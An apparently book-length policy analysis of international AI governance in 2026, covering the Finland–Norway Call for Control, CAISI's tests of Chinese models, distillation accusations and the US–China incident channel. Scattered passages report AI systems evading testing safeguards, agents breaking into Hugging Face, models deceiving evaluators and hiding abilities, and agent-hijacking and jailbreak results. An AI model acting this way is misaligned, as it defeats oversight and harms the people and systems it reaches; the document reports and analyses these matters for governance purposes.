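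### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

While the White House was restricting access, a larger group of governments argued for opening it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026), at the United Nations on 21 September. It refers to AI systems that have evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real computers, and describes the risks as ones to both "safety and security". Although its key word is "control", the appeal is safety framing by the definition used here because it names no hostile state and the danger it describes comes from the models themselves.

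The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also invited UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

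The appeal is not binding. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments have lost control of the companies rather than the technology, and should enforce existing laws. His objection is stronger against the proposed institution than against mandatory testing, which national governments could introduce separately.

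Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The United States, China, Britain and France did not. Britain's absence is striking, because mandatory testing with guaranteed access for evaluators would address the weakness that the White House exposed three days later. The British government gave no public reason. Signing a call for global oversight on the eve of Burnham's meeting with Trump might have caused Britain political trouble, but this is only a guess. In October the British and Canadian governments issued a text, bearing a British minister's name, that praised the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, for signing.

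The signatures also divide the Network's ten members in half:

| | Signed the Call at its launch | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| In the Five Eyes | Australia, Canada | United Kingdom, United States |
| Outside the Five Eyes | European Union, Kenya, Singapore | France, Japan, South Korea |

Two Five Eyes members backed an international institution, while the two that renamed their institutes did not, so membership evidently does not determine a government's position. This pattern suggests that security framing may reduce support for such an institution, but France, Japan and South Korea did not sign either, and the Japanese and South Korean institutes kept "safety" in their names.

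### Partners outside the Five Eyes

The American restrictions also mattered to Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Foreign interest in AISI's Claude Mythos results suggests that the institute has in effect tested American models on behalf of governments that cannot obtain them early. When the United States withholds a model from British testers, those governments also lose an independent assessment, and they have much less influence over the decision than Britain has.

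The British-Canadian channel does not appear to take away anything the three countries had, since nothing on record shows the Network exchanging findings of that kind. But the gap between close allies and other members could widen. In July, the Canadian institute listed the Network's members among the bodies that could receive techniques for defeating safeguards. In October, Canada and Britain named the Five Eyes as their channel for sensitive reports. These positions are compatible, because the October text says information-sharing will *include* Five Eyes channels and does not rule out others. Nobody has yet announced an equivalent channel for the Network as a whole.

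Besides being unfair, this arrangement could leave other countries exposed to crime. If Britain and Canada discover a way to use an AI agent for fraud and report it only through intelligence channels, criminals in Nairobi or Singapore may find the same method before local officials hear of it. Some reports will be too sensitive to circulate widely, but others could go to the Network once the developer has fixed the model.

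In June 2026 Britain and Canada used the Five Eyes cyber security partnership to issue a joint public call for organisations to act on AI-related cyber risks. Such a warning can be useful to any country, but it cannot replace the test results, because defenders elsewhere need to know which model behaved dangerously and under what conditions.

Singapore has sought wider arrangements. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that he signed the Call because the risks cross borders and safeguards would therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Another route to cooperation opened on 9 November, when governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The pledge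 would help countries outside the Five Eyes most if companies sent their warnings to all participating governments at the same time. Japan is not in the Five Eyes and did not sign the Call at its launch. It has fewer existing routes to cooperation than Singapore, so its new technical work with South Korea may matter more to it.

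## China outside the Network: a separate institute and American tests of Chinese models

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 but has never belonged to the Network. It did not sign the Seoul statement of May 2024 and was not among the governments that launched the Network in San Francisco that November. There appears to be no public record of why. The founders may have excluded China, Beijing may have declined, or nobody may have raised the question. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, from shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, still described China's part in the institutes' meetings and joint tests as uncertain.

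Rivalry is a likelier reason for China's absence from the Network than its lack of a safety institute at the time. Having no institute was a practical obstacle, but governments signed the Seoul statement, and China's could have done the same. When the Network first met, American officials were already setting up a taskforce to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The renamings came too late to explain China's absence.

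### China's own association

China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), held its launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025, three days before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute. DigiChina translated its Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first. The Chinese name uses *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", so Beijing has not had to choose between the two words as London and Washington did.

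At first the association had no visible leader and only a sparse English-language website. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) later named three prominent scientists among its leaders, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao. All three have voiced fears about AI that surpasses humans, and Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, so it has reason to look for allies in Beijing, but the scientists expressed these views themselves.

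The association has not done the kind of work the British institute is known for. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as an "engagement platform", set up mainly as China's voice in international discussions and not yet equipped for much research or testing of its own. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* considers it unlikely to take on a role like that of the British and American institutes in the short term. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, were more hopeful. They called its emergence a pivotal moment for governing the most capable models in China, but expected domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to shape what it could do.

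A body without testers could have attended the Network's meetings but contributed little to a joint test. An invitation would therefore have brought China into the Network's most practical work only if the association had recruited Chinese laboratories to do the testing.

The association has contact with people from Network countries. Its founding document calls for coordination among AI safety institutes, alongside work through the United Nations. Tsinghua AIIG, a governance institute at Tsinghua University, reported a workshop with more than 70 participants, including members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and science officials from foreign embassies. At the workshop, the association promised to continue its research on evaluating frontier models. However, inviting conference delegates is much easier than exchanging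 test results, and the association does not appear to have an agreement with any Network institute.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by developers, at the 2024 Seoul summit. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined before the Paris summit. Geopolitechs noticed that the organisers added the new names to a website two days before the summit without announcing them. American agencies later accused Zhipu and MiniMax of copying American models.

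### The American tests

The Commerce Department gave CAISI a list of tasks in June 2025, and President Trump's AI Action Plan added a political one in July. CAISI was to test Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", an instruction quoted by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the party. By August 2026 CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

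The first report, on DeepSeek, came out on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

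The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

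Howard Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's results do not support a conclusion that broad, because it had tested one Chinese company's models and "foreign AI" also includes French and British models.

The later reports contained less political commentary, and some of their results favoured the Chinese models.

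| Models | Published | Capability | Security, safeguards or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
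| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months before it | Resisted public hijacking attacks; never refused to build cyber exploits |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Well below the best American models in cyber-attack tests | Safeguards did not prevent exploit development |

CAISI (2026) measured the eight-month gap for V4 Pro with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

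*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

Under this formula the odds of success are e^(*θ* − *δ*), so the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every task. CAISI converts the capabilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI found that V4 Pro matched the capability of an older American model, GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

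V4 Pro did better on cost than its predecessors. It was cheaper than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more across all seven.

### How fair were the tests?

On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI got a lower result partly because it used tests that the developer could not have prepared for, including a private test of translating software between programming languages. V4 Pro scored 44% on that test, against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, which is good evidence that it did not pick tests to make a Chinese model look bad.

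The eight-month figure obscures large differences between subjects. V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics, so someone who wants a model for that would see hardly any gap, but it was far behind in software translation and abstract reasoning. The formula assumes that a model has one general ability, and the result depends on CAISI's decision to give five subjects equal weight.

Another drawback of private tests is that Chinese developers cannot check them. Sharing test materials can expose errors, as in the Network's first joint test, where Singapore found its mistake only after the three institutes had exchanged code and transcripts. As a partial precaution, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test, which would have exposed a basic error in the setup. DeepSeek's report gave no scores for the private software test or the hacking test, so CAISI could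 not check those results against the developer's figures. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to score models lower than other evaluators do on a widely used software benchmark, probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token limits.

The safeguard comparisons need more caution. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models with their developers' additional safeguards switched on. CAISI warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results. The comparison is fair for a business or a criminal who downloads GLM-5.2, but it may understate the protection for ordinary users of that service.

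The GLM-5.2 results were mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway.

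Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said that CAISI needed to publish what it was testing for, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He was discussing its agreements with American developers, but the political tests of Chinese models illustrate the same problem. CAISI treated censorship as a security risk in 2025, but a model that repeats party doctrine poses a different danger from one that helps someone break into a hospital's network. Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing censorship results, and asked Lutnick whether it would resume. He was pressing the Trump administration to do more adversary-focused work, so the change of government in 2025 cannot be the only source of security framing in Washington.

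### Testing a Chinese model with an ally

On 23 July 2026, before Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes two trials. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real weaknesses in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The other trial was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

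The testers called the results preliminary and noted that the simulated network had no active defenders. They also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. They were more cautious than Lutnick was in his comments on DeepSeek, although their subject was more alarming.

Two months later the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the same British institute until American agencies had tested them. The allies could test a Chinese model together much more easily, because neither government had to share an American company's secrets. Transformer had reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June, yet CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July. Either the block was short or officials made an exception for Chinese models. An exception would fit the mandate they had given CAISI.

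### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that this strengthened China's military and its capacity for cyber-attack. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) lists the American targets as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

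Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing. The September advisory contained more evidence, including which models each company had targeted, and came as the two governments prepared for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington and for talks on AI safety. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the companies allegedly used a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get round American restrictions. Anthropic had separately accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

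Beijing denied the charge. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength and told Washington to stop making false accusations. She added that the two countries, as major powers in AI, should cooperate more. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American distillation claims a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. These replies address the accusation of copying. Beijing does not appear to have published a detailed response to CAISI's scores.

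There are reasons to doubt the stronger American claims. American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work, but Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks it helped Chinese firms earlier and is not the main reason for their recent advances. His doubts carry some weight because OpenAI is one of the alleged victims. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* also reports that some legal specialists think distilling a closed model is probably not theft, although using fraudulent accounts is a separate question. Many companies distil their own models, and Nvidia and Microsoft signed an open letter in July against sweeping restrictions on the technique.

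The accusation harms scientific cooperation even if it is exaggerated. The institutes in the Network learned most from reading transcripts of a model's answers, and transcripts of American models are the kind of material that the agencies accuse Chinese firms of taking. A joint test would produce very little of it compared with the billions of tokens at issue, but an American official would find it hard to defend handing any over. Access is also mostly one-sided. CAISI can download Chinese models and test them without asking, while Anthropic's terms prohibit Chinese companies from using Claude. A Chinese laboratory could openly copy CAISI's method only with American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

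### Can China learn from these reports?

Chinese developers can use much of what CAISI publishes. Anyone can run ExploitBench, and CAISI explains the settings and statistics it used. Z.ai had published no results on cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so the American report was more informative on these subjects than the company's announcement.

Chinese companies often release models without publishing safety results. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) summarises research by SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis cautions that companies may test their models without publishing the results, and DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations. Chinese officials share some of the concerns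 behind the tests. In a governance framework of 14 September, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned that models might deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, and the Network's guidance deals with a closely related problem.

American developers get more from CAISI than Chinese ones do. On 25 September 2025, five days before the DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described how CAISI and the British institute had helped the two companies find and fix security problems. NIST gave no scores and left the details to the companies. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. These weaknesses resemble the hijacking that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models. OpenAI received the method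 of attack and a chance to repair its product, whereas DeepSeek's failure rate appeared in a government announcement that does not suggest CAISI had contacted the company.

Some of this difference would exist without any rivalry. OpenAI had invited the testers and could fix its own service, whereas DeepSeek could not recall copies of its model that people had already downloaded. Publishing a working attack on those copies would have helped criminals. CAISI could still have sent DeepSeek the details privately, as security researchers often do. The security framing gave it a reason not to, because its task was to warn Americans about a foreign product and nobody had asked it to make the product safer.

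American politicians used the test results to argue against Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for building up evidence about these models and calls for going "on offense" against the companies that make them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited NIST's finding that Zhipu's newest model was the most capable open-weight model for cyber-attacks. They concluded that Americans could no longer assume they had a safe six-month lead in that field. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that such measurements influence policy much. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but Americans still worry that China is catching up, because perceived threats matter more than benchmarks.

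The two House committees also described a case that harmed a Network member, South Korea. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees treated the attack as a warning to American businesses about Chinese AI. South Korean officials have as much reason as American officials to want DeepSeek's next model to refuse such work. CAISI has already measured how easily users could get DeepSeek's earlier models to do it.

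## The US–China government dialogue, 2024 to 2026

American agencies tested Chinese models without involving China, but the two governments also talked about AI. They held one round of talks in 2024 and did not resume until 2026. By then Washington was treating much of AI policy as a matter of national security, so the new talks are a useful test of the claim that security framing discourages rivals from cooperating.

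### Geneva and the long pause

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. According to the American account, the two sides compared their approaches to AI risks, and the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

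The Geneva meeting was about safety, but security officials were involved from the start. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Six months later, at a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a purely military agreement, affirming that human beings should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the commitment.

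The Biden administration tightened controls on chip exports again in December 2024, a month before Biden left office, and the Trump administration spent much of 2025 in a tariff dispute with Beijing. Official talks on AI did not resume until 2026. The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes cannot have caused the pause. When Peter Kyle announced the British change in Munich in February 2025, nine months had passed without a second round of talks, and the American institute still had its original name.

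### From Beijing to New York and Washington

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reopened the subject in mid-May 2026, while Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing. In an interview reported in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety and could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". This argument rests on relative gains but favours talks, since the leading country can take the risk. It would no longer hold if China caught up, and no Chinese official could use it at home.

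The two governments did not formalise the idea in May, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The case for doing so grew stronger in July, when about 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The American distillation accusations of 8 September then gave the two governments more reason to distrust each other.

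Twelve days later Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed a system in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described it as a communication channel, not a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the negotiators had left out export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account mentioned AI but not Bessent's proposal.

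Trump and Xi adopted the proposal, or something close to it, at their Washington summit on 24 and 25 September. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel to help defuse serious incidents. China confirmed both the next day. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* lists the dialogue and the channel among eight points of consensus, together with reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods.

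The White House called the new arrangement the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it respected the American wording. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China had used the same name for the Geneva talks, so the ministry was in effect presenting the new dialogue as a continuation of those talks.

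China's commerce ministry instead described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also placed the exchange within the trade consultations. One Chinese ministry thus traced the talks to Geneva and another to tariff negotiations, while the Americans used a third description. The two governments still agreed on what to do next, which gives the sceptics some support.

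### Whose danger is it?

The American proposals fit the definition of security framing only in part.

| Subject | American wording | Source of the danger | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Incidents that could threaten national security | Models from either country, by accident or misuse | Both |
| Non-state actors | Spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities | Criminals and terrorists | Security |
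| Runaway agents | Uncontrollable autonomous agents | The systems themselves | Safety |
| Use of force | Human involvement in major military operations | Each country's own armed forces | Security |
| Testing before release | Exchange of best practices | The models | Safety |

The second and third subjects come from remarks by Bessent, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans also wanted to raise cyber-attacks directed by AI and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

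The Americans mostly used the language of security, but they seldom cast China as the enemy. Terrorists who learn to make a pathogen threaten Beijing as much as Washington. In terms of the sharing game, the Americans were stressing the shared danger. They had also given the job to finance and trade officials instead of the security bodies that usually handle issues framed this way.

Bessent did not keep to this language. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber-attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This remark presented China as a rival and the source of the danger, although he also described it as a partner against that danger in the same interview.

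### One Chinese word

Because *ānquán* means both safety and security, official translations are a poor guide to which one Beijing means. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in English that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI", a phrase quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese behind "security risks" is almost certainly *ānquán fēngxiǎn*, which a translator could equally have translated as "safety risks". Xi then said that AI should remain under human control, which is a safety concern on any definition.

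Chinese can distinguish safety from security. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese documents use *ānquán* for nuclear safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, and *ānbǎo* for nuclear security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage. Chinese officials have not adopted *ānbǎo* for AI. China therefore has no equivalent of the British and American renamings, and nobody can compare its cooperation before and after such a change.

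In domestic policy, *ānquán* also has a political meaning that neither "safety" nor "security" has. Xi's "holistic" national security doctrine, introduced in 2014, covers food, culture and ecology as well as defence, and its official list of fields now includes AI. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require Chinese companies to carry out an *ānquán* assessment before offering the public a chatbot able to influence opinion. The national committee that wrote the accompanying test standard put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks.

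The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, which helps diplomats write a sentence that both governments can sign, since each can read its own concerns into it. The ambiguity will be less helpful when they have to define an incident. If an American chatbot spread banned political material in China, a Chinese regulator could call it an *ānquán* incident, and an American official would call it free speech. CAISI has a similar problem, because it has tested Chinese models for party propaganda under the heading of security.

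### Beijing's objections and the chip rule

Xi has objected to governments "overstretching" the idea of national security. Chinese officials usually mean that Washington uses it to justify restrictions on ordinary trade and technology, such as blacklists and limits on chip sales. China's own broad security doctrine makes the objection less convincing, but it helps explain why Chinese state media suspect that safety talks are another form of containment.

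On 12 November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed the new dialogue as a way of managing risk and preventing misuse, but said that Washington was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. It wanted cooperation to come first and competition to stay within limits, and told the United States not to politicise technology or divide countries into camps. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, although he expected cooperation on some subjects of common interest.

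On 16 November, four days after the editorial, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence was still the H200, which he called the company's second tier. He also said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them.

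Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out and still claimed agreement on AI. Greer's September decision to keep chips out of the talks had therefore held despite the rule. In Geneva, by contrast, the Chinese delegation had used a meeting on risk to complain about the controls. Keeping chips out gives the talks part of the separation Thorbecke recommended.

The separation suits the United States better than China, though, because the United States can tighten its controls without losing anything in the AI talks, while China cannot raise its main grievance there. Chinese officials may have accepted this because they value the alerts. They may also have wanted the tariff cuts that the same negotiators were arranging, in which case their patience on AI depends on progress in the trade talks.

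### The understanding in Shenzhen

Bessent announced the result of the Shenzhen meeting on CNBC on 20 November, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, including which target to strike, while the second covers only the start of a large operation.

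The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the American public broadcaster. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent risks from AI and keep it under human control, but did not mention military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Both governments have therefore confirmed only the general principle of human control, and the evidence for the military rule is Bessent's own statement.

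Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). One question, raised on Centrum.cz, is whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If approving the operation is enough, an officer who does so in the morning would count as "involved" in everything an automated system does that afternoon, even if the officer never sees a target.

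The 2024 commitment in Peru was narrower but firmer. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both countries already reserved for their top leaders, and the White House put the commitment in writing. In Shenzhen the presidents took on a much broader subject, in which speed gives an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He agreed with the two presidents that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people.

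Liao also said that there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, worsen or prolong a war. American and Chinese analysts could write such scenarios together without revealing how either military uses AI, and the scenarios would show the governments which decisions a rule needs to cover. Neither government has announced any such work.

### Does the channel work?

Three public accounts of the next round contradict one another slightly. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and outside experts expected the talks at or around it. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the round within the trade consultations. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month. As of early December, neither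 government appears to have published a result, so it is unclear whether the round took place.

In September the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would send. By mid-November, public statements still left unclear who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is no public sign that either government has used the channel.

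For a channel to work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they need technical staff to handle the messages, perhaps in their existing safety institutions. Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a notification is an agent that gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission.

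The July attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting comes first. According to OpenAI's report, the agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that they were probably its own. The US government could hardly have warned anyone that week, because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were involved. In October, Trump's AI task force told developers to report security incidents, so the American side now meets the first of Triolo's conditions on paper.

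Even a prompt alert has to be believable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, gives the example of an accidental AI cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were Chinese and the attack came from American servers, a message from Washington calling it an accident might prevent retaliation, but a government that had attacked on purpose would have reason to send the same message. To be convincing, Washington would have to add evidence, such as which model was running, what task it had been given and a record of its actions. Some of that evidence would expose an American company's secrets to a government that Washington accuses of stealing such secrets. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

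Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a patchy record. The Straits Times reports that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. No technical standard would have fixed that, because the problem was that the calls went unanswered. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two sides will use it well. He also notes that it excludes the private companies that run the models.

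Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS is more hopeful. He says the channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed for an AI crisis, and that it "acknowledges the existence of shared vulnerabilities" without requiring strategic trust first. He suggests named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, so that each side can establish facts and intentions early. Talk of rivalry makes sharing information politically sensitive, according to essays from his own centre, but an alert about a runaway AI agent may be one of the few messages a rival can send without seeming to give anything away.

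### Testing before release

Bessent raised the subject closest to the Network's work in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries and said their interests would not always coincide.

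Whether this would amount to scientific cooperation depends on what "best practices" means. The Network and NIST already publish their guidance, so exchanging it would be easy to agree on but would add little. A joint test like the Network's first one would add more. American and Chinese testers could run a public mathematics test on a Chinese open-weight model, so neither side would have to show the other an unreleased model or a dangerous question.

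No account of the talks names CAISI or China's AI safety association as a participant. Treasury and commerce officials can agree to an exchange, but they can't explain why one laboratory's score is lower than another's. The two countries also test for different purposes. Chinese companies must pass an assessment that gives high priority to political content before they offer a chatbot to the public, while American developers submit models to CAISI voluntarily. A list of shared practices would have to leave out much of what the Chinese assessment covers.

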